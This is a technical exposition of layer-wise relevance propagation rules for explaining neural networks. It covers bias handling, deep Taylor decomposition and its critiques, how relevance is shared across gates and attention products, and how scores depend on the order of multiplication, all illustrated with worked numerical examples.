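Let z⁺ stand for z if it is positive and for zero otherwise, and let z⁻ stand for z if it is negative and for zero otherwise. Let Pⱼ be the sum of the inputs' positive contributions to neuron j, and Nⱼ the sum of their negative ones. For a positive zⱼ, the gamma-rule adds γ times each positive contribution, where γ is a positive number:

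sᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γPⱼ)

The numerators sum to zⱼ − bⱼ + γPⱼ, so the bias absorbs a fraction bⱼ/(zⱼ + γPⱼ) of the relevance. This fraction shrinks towards zero as γ grows. If zⱼ is negative, Achtibat and colleagues boost the negative contributions instead. Boosting the positive ones could make the denominator zero, as it would for contributions of 1 and −2 with γ = 1 and no bias.

The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues divides the positive and negative contributions separately. It has two parameters, α and β, with α = 1 + β and β at least zero:

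sᵢⱼ = (1 + β)·zᵢⱼ⁺/Pⱼ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/Nⱼ

The fractions zᵢⱼ⁺/Pⱼ sum to 1, and so do the fractions zᵢⱼ⁻/Nⱼ. The inputs' shares therefore sum to (1 + β) − β = 1, so the inputs receive all of the neuron's relevance. This proof needs at least one contribution of each sign. If a neuron has only positive contributions and the software sets the undefined second term to zero, the neuron passes down 1 + β times the relevance it received.

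For a neuron without a bias, the basic rule is the alpha-beta rule with β = −Nⱼ/zⱼ, but this β varies from neuron to neuron and has no upper limit. For example, contributions of 100 and −99.9 give β = 999. Fixing β at 1 would give these inputs fractions of 2 and −1.

With β = 0, the alpha-beta rule becomes the z-plus rule, sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺/Pⱼ. It ignores negative contributions, and the gamma-rule approaches it as γ grows. The z-plus rule conserves relevance whenever at least one input makes a positive contribution. If a neuron is active only because of a positive bias, Pⱼ is zero and the rule is undefined. One can then add the bias to Pⱼ as another contributor, so that it absorbs its share of the relevance.

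The table applies these rules to the example neuron. The alpha-beta and z-plus rules leave the bias out here.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Stabilizer | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | – | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | – | – | 2 |
| Z-plus | 2 | 0 | – | – | 2 |

Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently lack implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 1), where f = 5. The z-plus rule applied directly to f gives 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. We can also compute f in two steps, as the sum of u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + 2x₂. Then u has a relevance of 1, which all goes to x₁, and v has a relevance of 4, which is split equally between x₁ and x₂.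 The scores become 3 and 2, which still sum to 5 but depend on how the network computes f. The basic rule gives 4 and 1 in both cases.

### Activation functions

The activation function xⱼ = g(zⱼ) has one input and one output, so relevance does not need to be divided among inputs. The identity rule passes the relevance of xⱼ unchanged to zⱼ and always conserves it.

The next step can still fail if zⱼ is zero and its relevance is not, because the step divides that relevance by the weighted sum zⱼ. This can happen with a sigmoid, which returns 0.5 for an input of zero. Functions with g(0) = 0, such as ReLU and GELU, avoid the problem if the rules above them give no relevance to a neuron whose output is zero. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and is common in transformers.

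### Three treatments of the bias

Treating the bias as an extra neuron is numerically safe, and Achtibat and colleagues do so. But the input scores then leave out the relevance that the biases absorb, and a heatmap alone doesn't show how much that is.

Spreading the bias equally over the n inputs restores the sum. Under the basic rule, input i receives the fraction (zᵢⱼ + bⱼ/n)/zⱼ. In the example neuron, x₁ gets 3.5 and x₂ gets −1.5, which sum to 2. But a zero-valued input now gets a score too, and Achtibat and colleagues point out that this can ruin the next step of the backward pass.

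For example, let a neuron have inputs (0, 2), weights (3, 1) and a bias of 1. Its output is 3, and spreading the bias equally gives the first input a score of 0.5. Suppose this input is itself a linear neuron that received contributions of 4 and −4. With ε = 0.000001, the epsilon-rule assigns these contributions scores of 2 million and −2 million. The scores sum to zero, so the stabilizer absorbs the whole 0.5, and spreading the bias still fails to conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues saw scores explode like this when they spread the bias of a softmax.

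The remaining choice is to leave out the bias and divide by the sum of the inputs' contributions. For the example neuron, this sum is 1, so the relevance of 2 becomes 6 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The scores still add up to 2, but each is twice the input's actual contribution. Signs can also flip. With contributions of 3 and −4 and a bias of 2, the output is 1 but the contributions sum to −1, so the input that raises the output gets −3 and the one that lowers it gets 4.

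Leaving the bias out is safer with the alpha-beta rule, because that rule never adds contributions of opposite sign in a denominator, so its signs cannot flip. Leaving the bias out still hides its role, however, and still fails for a neuron activated only by its bias.

### Euler's theorem and gradient × input

A result from calculus gives the sum of the gradient × input scores without any backward bookkeeping. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ:

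f(cx) = cᵏf(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(cx) = kcᵏ⁻¹f(x)

and setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) = k·f(x)

It holds wherever f is differentiable. Gradient × input is therefore complete when k = 1. The scores sum to twice the output for a product of two inputs, where k = 2, and to zero for a normalization with no added constants, where k = 0.

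ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous of degree 1. If we double every input, each weighted sum in the first layer doubles. No sum changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on and their outputs double too. The same happens in every later layer, so the network's output also doubles. This argument works for any positive factor.

In any ReLU network, with or without biases, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input, because the division by a neuron's value cancels, as in the first worked example. The relevance of each neuron j is therefore R(j) = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ.

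Euler's theorem also tells us what the biases absorb. A ReLU network with biases is not homogeneous in x, but if we multiply the inputs and all the biases by c, the output is multiplied by c too. Treating the biases as additional variables, we get

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The last sum runs over every bias in the network and equals the relevance that the biases absorb under the basic rule. A user can calculate it with one ordinary gradient computation to check how incomplete a heatmap is.

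LRP and gradient × input stop agreeing when the activation function is not homogeneous. For an input of 1, GELU returns about 0.84 and has a derivative of about 1.08, so gradient × input assigns 1.08 to an output of 0.84. The basic rule combined with the identity rule assigns exactly the output, 0.84, because it multiplies by the ratio g(z)/z instead of the derivative g′(z).

### Deep Taylor decomposition

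Conservation leaves a wide choice of rules, and Bach and colleagues had chosen theirs largely by judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive the rules from a principle instead. (The journal version appeared in 2017.) They begin with the first-order Taylor expansion of a function around a reference point x̃:

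f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

Taylor decomposition expands the function f around a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, and takes each first-order term as the relevance of one input. A good root point for a picture of a building would be the same picture with only the building blurred. The scores are complete if the higher-order terms vanish, but these terms generally don't. Finding the nearest root of a whole network is also slow and sometimes impossible.

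Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one difficult expansion with an easy one for each neuron. It requires a relevance model, a function that gives a neuron's relevance in terms of the activations in the layer below. In a network with one hidden layer whose outputs are simply added, each hidden neuron's relevance is its own activation, so the relevance model is ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b).

To find a root point, we start at x and move along a direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. The function is linear along the way, so there are no higher-order terms, and the relevance of input i is

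Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R(j)

The fractions sum to 1 for every direction v that reaches a root. Conservation therefore holds even with a bias, which never receives a share of its own. But the direction determines the scores, as the example neuron demonstrates:

| Direction v | Root point | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | (0.4, 2.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Only the inputs with positive weights | (⅓, 2) | 2 | 0 |
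| All the inputs | (−1, −2) | 6 | −4 |

Moving along the weights leads to the nearest root, and Montavon and colleagues call the result the w²-rule because each input's share is proportional to its squared weight. Moving only the inputs with positive weights gives the z-plus rule. Moving all inputs gives the basic rule without the bias, but its root point has negative coordinates. Montavon and colleagues would rule this root out when the inputs come from a layer of ReLUs, which can't output negative values.

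They wanted scores that were complete and never negative. They restricted biases to zero or below so that an admissible root would always exist. For pixels, which have a lowest and highest possible value, they derived another rule that keeps the root within that range.

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, and its relevance model is unknown. Montavon and colleagues either train a small network to predict the relevance or approximate it as the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant. The approximation requires no training, and the constant cancels when a neuron divides its relevance. Their derivation then gives the z-plus rule for every layer except the first.

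One test of conservation used a network that received two handwritten digits side by side and was trained to return 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost much of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved all of it, and its training-free version also did so in a deeper network. The experiment confirms the algebra but does not establish that the chosen root points lead to correct explanations.

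### Objections to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify the rules. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. The first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer cannot enlarge this region, and note that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves little space in each one for a root point.

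Even with the restriction on biases, the origin can be in a different linear region from the input. For example, with a bias of −1, ReLU(wx − 1) is zero at the origin, so the origin is a root. But the gradient there is also zero, so the origin is in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

Their main argument depends on whether the root point x̃ moves when the input x changes slightly. If x̃ stays fixed within a region, the recursive expansion reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, which is gradient × input with a shifted origin. Deep Taylor decomposition then still relies on the noisy gradients it was meant to avoid. If x̃ does move, its own derivative enters the formula for the layer below. The theory does not restrict that derivative, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

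Sixt and Landgraf also computed the root points for 1,000 inputs to a small, untrained network with three layers. With every rule they tried, some root points had a different gradient from the input's and so lay in a different linear region. Some root points produced the same output as the input, so the difference between the root point and the input could not account for that output. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but this result does not show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

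Despite these objections, the z-plus rule still conserves relevance, because its fractions sum to 1 whether or not its root point is valid. But the objections remove the justification for calling it the correct conserving rule, so the user has to judge it by its results. Researchers have since looked for other foundations. *Playing the Network Backward* derives both gradients and the whole alpha-beta family from equilibria of a two-player game on the network's graph.

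### How positive-only rules lose the upper layers

The z-plus rule itself has a more practical problem. Sixt and Landgraf build on a result they published with Maximilian Granz in 2020. When every layer uses only positive fractions, the heatmap becomes almost independent of the upper layers, and randomizing the last layer's weights or explaining a different class barely changes it.

The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, while neuron B does the reverse. If all the relevance starts at A, the split one layer down is 70 to 30, and if it starts at B, the split is 30 to 70. After a second layer with the same fractions, the splits are 58 to 42 and 42 to 58. After five layers, they are about 50.5 to 49.5 and 49.5 to 50.5, so the starting neuron hardly affects the result.

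For a general proof, suppose that each neuron passes at least a fraction δ of its relevance to each of the n neurons below. If the same total is distributed among the upper neurons in two different ways, this guaranteed share gives each lower neuron δ times the total in both cases, so it cancels in the comparison. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − nδ, can carry a difference downward, so the total absolute difference shrinks to at most 1 − nδ times its previous value in every layer. Real layers contain many negative contributions, to which the z-plus rule gives nothing. For a single layer, δ may therefore be zero, but several layers together can still connect every upper neuron to every lower one.

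Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of fractions, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all proportional. The heatmap is then a fixed pattern multiplied by the total relevance. Conservation sets that total to f(x), so the scores can be complete while their pattern contains almost no information about which output they explain. Rules with negative fractions do not force this convergence, because they can also enlarge differences.

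Some evidence seems to contradict this result. Arras, Osman and Samek tested the z-plus rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that its heatmaps highlighted the relevant objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps looked the same whether they explained the correct answer or a wrong one, but they changed when the question changed. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations through which the relevance later passes. The heatmap could therefore highlight the right object without reflecting the answer. This is strong evidence against using the z-plus rule throughout such a network, and it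 also shows that checking whether a heatmap highlights the right object is a weak test of an explanation.

One remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers of image classifiers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them. Their heatmaps changed with the class being explained. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but object that the convolutional part still produces a fixed pattern, which the upper layers can only brighten or darken on a coarse grid, such as 8 × 8 cells.

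Alexander Binder and other developers of LRP replied in 2023 that randomizing the upper layers is a poor test. A channel with large activations is likely to influence the output strongly whatever the weights above it, so a faithful heatmap should change only partly. This is a reasonable defence against the randomization result, but it does not explain why the heatmaps for a correct and a wrong answer should match when the network has not changed.

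### Bounds on conserving rules

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how large LRP scores can become. It represents a layer with n inputs and m outputs as a matrix M of fractions, with one column for each output, and calls a rule conserving if every column sums to 1.

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Binder and colleagues state that every conserving rule has √(m/n) as one of its singular values, but their proof shows only that the largest singular value is at least √(m/n). For example, if two outputs both give all their relevance to the first of two inputs, then M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its singular values are √2 and 0, but the theorem as worded requires one of them to be 1.

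Their upper bound for the alpha-beta rule is sound. In each column, the positive fractions sum to 1 + β and the negative ones to −β, so the squares of the entries sum to at most (1 + β)² + β². With m columns, the largest singular value is at most

√m · √((1 + β)² + β²)

This bound does not depend on the weights. The corresponding bound for gradients is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, which can be very large. The basic rule has no such bound because its denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

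The factor √m makes the bound loose for wide layers, so Binder and colleagues also bound the scores directly. If the relevance at the output is 1, then after t layers of the alpha-beta rule the positive scores sum to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ. When β = 0, every score lies between 0 and 1. The gamma-rule has a similar bound if γ is large enough that, in every neuron with positive contributions, the absolute value of the negative contributions' sum is less than √γ times the sum of the positive ones.

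Conservation gives a tighter limit for the alpha-beta rule, with a shorter derivation. Each layer can multiply the total of the absolute scores by at most 1 + 2β, and the signed total stays at 1. After t layers, the positive scores therefore sum to at most ((1 + 2β)ᵗ + 1)/2. For β = 1 and ten layers, this is 29,525, compared with 524,288 from the published formula. Both are worst cases, but they show how quickly positive and negative scores can grow while their sum stays the same.

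Binder and colleagues use the bounds to study averages of heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, a common way to reduce noise. The number of copies needed for a given precision grows with the square of the range of the scores. Because the range for the alpha-beta rule does not depend on the weights, they expect its averages to converge faster than those of gradients. They also cite this independence, which critics object to, as the reason randomizing a network's weights changes LRP heatmaps so little.

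They tested the prediction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they made two sets of altered copies, averaged the heatmaps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. For the image classifier ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per set, the median distance was 447 times as large for gradients as for the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Much of this gap reflects the different scales of the scores. When they rescaled the heatmaps to equal length, the ratio fell to 2.2, and with β = 1 the rescaled ratio was 1.0. For a small vision transformer and the gamma-rule with γ = 1,000, rescaling reduced the ratio from 1,235 to 0.4, so gradients were then more stable.

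A stable attribution method is not necessarily faithful, since one that always gave every pixel the same share would settle immediately. Binder and colleagues presented *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, and the supplement to that version adds a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ too low, both of which give negative contributions more influence. On the vision transformer, the researchers considered γ = 10 too low and γ = 1,000 appropriate. At γ = 1,000, the gamma-rule is close to the z-plus rule.

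## Products and gates: the proof of conservation

The rules for linear layers divide a sum, in which each input has a term of its own. Networks also multiply values that they have computed, and a product has no separate terms to hand out. In many products one factor, the gate, controls how much of the other factor, the signal, passes through:

z = g·s

When a gate g = 0.5 multiplies a signal s = 4, the output z = g·s is 2. The derivative of z is s with respect to g and g with respect to s, so gradient × input assigns g·s = 2 to each factor. By Euler's theorem, the scores sum to 4, twice the output, because the product is homogeneous of degree 2. For a product of N factors, the scores sum to N times the output.

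The excess compounds with depth, so relevance that passed through ten such products in a row would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the doubling in language models whose feed-forward layers contain gates, and removes it by dividing the gradient by 2 at each multiplication.

The problem has also affected comparisons between attribution methods. Ancona and colleagues tested several on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and uses gates to control its memory. They passed ordinary gradients through the network's products. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) objected in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that this breaks conservation at every product and so makes the LRP results for that network inconclusive.

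### Conservation for any share

Let R be the relevance of z. Suppose a rule gives a share λ of it to the gate and the remaining 1 − λ to the signal. The two scores sum to

λR + (1 − λ)R = R

so the product conserves relevance. The proof assumes nothing about λ, which can differ between products, depend on g and s, be negative or exceed 1. With N factors, any shares λ₁, …, λ_N that sum to 1 conserve relevance for the same reason.

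The earlier proof for whole networks requires each node to pass down all the relevance it receives, and product nodes now meet this requirement. The attribution scores for a network of sums, products and activation functions are therefore complete for every choice of shares, except for the relevance that biases and stabilizers absorb.

In the example, the gate and the signal could receive relevances of 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or even −5 and 7. All four splits satisfy conservation, while gradient × input violates it by assigning twice the relevance available. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*. If a rule for a·b conserves relevance, is linear in the relevance it receives and otherwise uses only the values of the factors, then it assigns a fraction w(a, b) of the relevance to a and the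 remaining 1 − w(a, b) to b, where w can be any function.

Choosing that function requires a second principle. The same is true of propagation rules in general, according to a theorem in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026). Each rule is the only admissible flow of relevance that matches a given reference, which is a set of signed proportions taken from the forward pass. Choosing a rule therefore amounts to choosing a reference, and the theorem doesn't determine which reference the user should choose.

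### Four sharing rules

Arras and colleagues list four rules that researchers have used for gates in LSTMs. The gate there is a sigmoid of a weighted sum u, so it lies between 0 and 1. The signal is the hyperbolic tangent of another weighted sum t, which lies between −1 and 1. Two of the rules use u and t to set the shares:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Shares for u = −1, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
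| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 and 1 |
| Half | R/2 | R/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Proportional | u/(u + t) · R | t/(u + t) · R | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Absolute value | abs(u)/(abs(u) + abs(t)) · R | abs(t)/(abs(u) + abs(t)) · R | 0.25 and 0.75 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule has the same weakness as the basic rule for linear layers, which is that the shares become very large when u and t nearly cancel. With u = −2.9 and t = 3, the shares are −29 and 30. A stabilizer in the denominator limits the shares but absorbs some relevance. In one experiment, Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilizer from 0.001 to 0.2 before the proportional rule became numerically stable.

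The proportional and absolute-value rules are also hard to justify. In a linear layer, proportional shares reflect what each input adds to the neuron's value. Here the network never adds u to t, so a fraction of u + t does not describe any step of the computation. Both rules assign no relevance to a half-open gate, where u = 0. When u = −6 and t = 3, the gate is almost shut (the sigmoid returns about 0.002), yet the absolute-value rule gives it two thirds of the relevance.

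Splitting the relevance in proportion to the factors themselves, instead of u and t, would not help. Doubling the gate and halving the signal leaves their product unchanged, but the gate's share of the relevance would rise, for example from a ninth for 0.5 × 4 to a third for 1 × 2.

### The argument for signal-take-all

Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), arguing that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. Suppose the product z = 2 is added to another term of 6, for an output of 8. The product receives a relevance of 2, all of which goes to the signal. If the gate drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the product and the signal's relevance both fall to 1. The gate therefore changes the signal's relevance, even though the gate's own score is always zero.

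*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (Poerner, Schütze and Roth, 2018) describes gates under this rule as time-step-specific weights. Like ordinary weights, they receive no relevance. In code, one treats the gate as a constant during the backward pass. The product is then linear in the signal, so gradient × input gives the signal a relevance of exactly 2.

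Arras and colleagues later supported the rule with Deep Taylor decomposition, which expands a neuron's relevance around a root point where it is zero. They model the relevance of the product as

R = c · sigmoid(u) · tanh(t)

where c is a constant. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has t = 0. The nearest one keeps u as it is and changes only t. Expanding around (u, 0) gives two first-order terms:

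gate: c · sigmoid′(u) · tanh(0) · (u − u) = 0

signal: c · sigmoid(u) · tanh′(0) · (t − 0) = c · sigmoid(u) · t

The gate's term is zero, as the rule requires. The signal's term is not quite R, because it contains t where R contains tanh(t). The difference is the Taylor remainder:

c · sigmoid(u) · (tanh(t) − t)

For t = 0.5 the signal's term is 1.08 times R, and for t = 2 it is 2.07 times R. Signal-take-all still gives the signal R, which amounts to assigning it the remainder too. If the network uses the identity or an active ReLU instead of the hyperbolic tangent, the remainder is zero and the derivation is exact.

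This derivation assumes that the gate cannot reach zero. If either factor can be zero, the product of g = 0.5 and s = 4 has its nearest root at (0, 4), a distance of 0.5, while the root at (0.5, 0) is a distance of 4 away. Expanding around the nearer root gives all the relevance to g. The argument therefore does not extend to the product of a query and a key in attention, where both factors can take any value and neither is obviously the gate. It also fails if the signal is itself a sigmoid, because the product then has no root. Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for that case.

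A more practical objection is that signal-take-all gives no relevance to inputs that act only through gates. If g depends only on x₁ and s only on x₂, x₁ always scores zero, even if changing it would shut the gate and remove the whole output. Arras and colleagues found this problem in a simple game where coins counted only after the player had picked up a moneybag. The network used the moneybag to open a gate, and signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance.

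### The argument for equal shares

Achtibat and colleagues use the uniform rule, which gives each of N factors R/N. For two factors this is the half rule. They derive it in two ways.

The first derivation is a Taylor expansion at the input itself. Let f be the product of all N factors. Each factor times its derivative equals f, so the first-order terms sum to N·f. This overshoots the product by (N − 1)·f, and the expansion needs a constant of −(N − 1)·f to make up the difference. Dividing that constant equally gives each factor

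f − (N − 1)·f/N = f/N

Leaving the constant out and rescaling the terms gives the same result as dividing the constant equally. Elsewhere, dividing a constant equally can give relevance to a zero-valued input and make the next step explode. This does not happen with a product, because if any factor is zero, the output is also zero and receives no relevance under the rules above it. Leaving a constant out can flip the signs of the scores elsewhere, but here the remaining terms sum to N·f, which has the same sign as f.

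Arras and colleagues list the half rule as having no derivation from Deep Taylor decomposition. Achtibat and colleagues disagree because they expand the function at a different point, the input. The original form of the theory requires expansion at a root point, where the function is zero. The function is not zero at the input, so their expansion departs from that form.

Their other derivation uses Shapley values with a baseline of zero. If the factors change from zero to their actual values one at a time, the product stays at zero until the last one changes, so that factor gets credit for the whole output f. Each of the N factors comes last in 1/N of the possible orders, so its average credit is f/N.

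This argument is exact, but the equal shares depend on the baseline. For a baseline (g′, s′), the Shapley values of a two-factor product are

gate: (g − g′)(s + s′)/2

signal: (s − s′)(g + g′)/2

If the signal's baseline is zero, these always sum to g·s, whatever g′ is. For g = 0.5 and s = 4 they are:

| Baseline of the gate | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 (its actual value) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
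| 1 (fully open) | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The half rule and signal-take-all are both Shapley values of the same product, but they use different baselines for the gate. The baseline is a shut gate for the half rule and the gate's present value for signal-take-all. With an open gate as the baseline (a value of 1), a half-open gate gets a negative score because it lets through less than an open one. A shut gate is a natural baseline for explaining why anything came through, but for a gate that is normally open, a baseline of 1 seems at least as reasonable.

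*MambaLIFT* (2026), an attribution method for image models that multiply several computed quantities, lets the user set such references. For a product abc with references a′, b′ and c′, let Δa = a − a′, and likewise for b and c. The change in the product expands into terms with one difference, such as Δa·b′·c′, terms with two, such as Δa·Δb·c′, and the term Δa·Δb·Δc. Factor a receives

Δa·b′·c′ + ½·Δa·Δb·c′ + ½·Δa·b′·Δc + ⅓·Δa·Δb·Δc

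These are the Shapley values of the product. When all the references are zero, only the last term remains and each factor gets a third, as under the uniform rule. This equivalence holds only for a single product. *MambaLIFT* notes that its scores for the whole network are not Shapley values, and the same caution applies to the uniform rule.

One can also choose the shares by experiment. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related backward method for language models, in which the weights of the paths through each layer need only sum to 1. Jantsch and colleagues varied the share p that goes to the content being moved, such as the value vectors, with the rest going to the gates, queries and keys that control it. On a set of factual sentences to complete, scores for input tokens were most faithful when p was between 0.5 and 0.7, while scores for individual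 attention heads and neurons were best at about 0.2. They settled on 0.5 as a compromise. The best value changed with the units being scored, which gives little support to the idea of a single correct λ.

### Matrix multiplication

Attention multiplies a matrix A of attention weights by a matrix V of value vectors. Each entry of the output is a sum of products:

O(j,p) = Σᵢ A(j,i) · V(i,p)

Here j is the token that receives information, i is a token that supplies it, and p is a position in the value vector. We need one kind of rule for the sum and the other for the products inside it.

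Suppose we apply the epsilon-rule to each matrix in turn, treating the other as fixed weights. Let R(j,p) be the relevance of O(j,p), and leave out the stabilizer for now. The entries receive

R of A(j,i) = Σ_p A(j,i)·V(i,p) · R(j,p)/O(j,p)

R of V(i,p) = Σ_j A(j,i)·V(i,p) · R(j,p)/O(j,p)

The total relevance of A is the sum of the first expression over all j and i. For each output entry, the sum over i of A(j,i)·V(i,p) is O(j,p), which cancels the denominator and leaves R(j,p). The total for A is therefore the sum of all R(j,p), which is the total relevance of O. The same argument gives the same total for V, so the two matrices together receive twice the relevance of the output.

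Achtibat and colleagues restore conservation by applying two rules in sequence. The epsilon-rule first divides R(j,p) among the products A(j,i)·V(i,p), which are the terms of a sum. The uniform rule then splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors. This puts a factor of ½ in front of both expressions, so A and V each receive half of the total R. With a stabilizer, the matrix product loses the fraction ε/(O + ε) of each positive entry's relevance, as a linear layer does.

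Suppose one token attends equally to two others, with attention weights A = (0.5, 0.5) and values V = (1, 3). The products are 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is O = 2, which we take as the relevance.

| Method | A₁ | A₂ | V₁ | V₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-rule on both factors | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Epsilon-rule, then uniform rule | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Signal-take-all, with V as the signal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

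The two attention weights are equal, but the second receives three times as much relevance because it multiplies a larger value. In the last row, freezing the weights turns the product into a linear layer, which needs no halving. Unequal splits would also work, because multiplying the scores in the first row by λ for A and by 1 − λ for V always gives a sum of 2.

The proof requires O(j,p) to be nonzero. When O(j,p) is close to zero, the products can receive very large scores of opposite sign, as in a linear layer. Halving does not prevent this.

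Achtibat and colleagues credit Hila Chefer and colleagues with an earlier proof of the doubling. Chefer and colleagues corrected the doubling in 2021 by rescaling the two sets of scores after each product. This rescaling also conserves relevance, but it does not follow from a Taylor expansion. The z-plus rule doubles relevance in the same way when applied to both matrices, because each matrix receives the full total.

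The product of queries and keys has the same form, and Achtibat and colleagues treat it the same way. If the softmax between the two products passed on all the relevance it received, half would go to the values, a quarter to the queries and a quarter to the keys.

### When the order of multiplication matters

These quarters and halves come from multiplying two factors at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. Its example is f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so f = 24.

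If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, the half rule divides an output relevance of 24 into 12 for x₃ and 12 for the product x₁x₂. It then divides the product's 12 into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network instead multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

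Both sets of scores are complete, and every step conserves relevance. But the two networks compute the same function and the half rule gives them different scores, so it violates implementation invariance. The leave-one-out scores are 24 for every input in both networks, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero.

The effect grows with the number of factors. A factor reached after d splits receives 1/2ᵈ of the total relevance. If a network multiplies ten factors one after another, the last receives half of the relevance and the first two receive 1/512 each, although the product depends on all ten in the same way.

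The z-plus rule already violated implementation invariance in a linear network because it treats positive and negative contributions differently. The new example violates it even though all the numbers are positive and the rule treats both factors alike. A defender of LRP could reply that a method that explains a computation step by step should give different answers for different steps. That is reasonable when two networks reach the same output by different mechanisms, but much weaker here, where they differ only in the order of multiplication.

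### A test with linear attention

You et al. checked whether the problem also appears in a trained network. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the output is QKᵀV, where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. This product can be computed as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). The order matters in practice because it changes the size of the intermediate matrix. For a sequence of 196 tokens and vectors of length 32, QKᵀ has 38,416 entries, while KᵀV has 1,024.

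In their experiment, You and colleagues shrank the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to 14 × 14 pixels and fed each image to the network as a sequence of 196 pixels. The network had one attention layer and a linear output layer, and reached 85% accuracy. They compared two versions of the network that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of the two matrix products. For each image, they computed the correlation between the two versions' pixel scores, and then averaged the correlations over images.

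The correlation was 0.79 for AttnLRP, the variant by Achtibat and colleagues, and 1.0 for both integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores. The result for integrated gradients was guaranteed because that method uses only the function's values and derivatives.

The rules cause the gap. Computing (QKᵀ)V gives half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while computing Q(KᵀV) gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. All three matrices come from the same pixels, which may be why the final scores still agree as well as they do.

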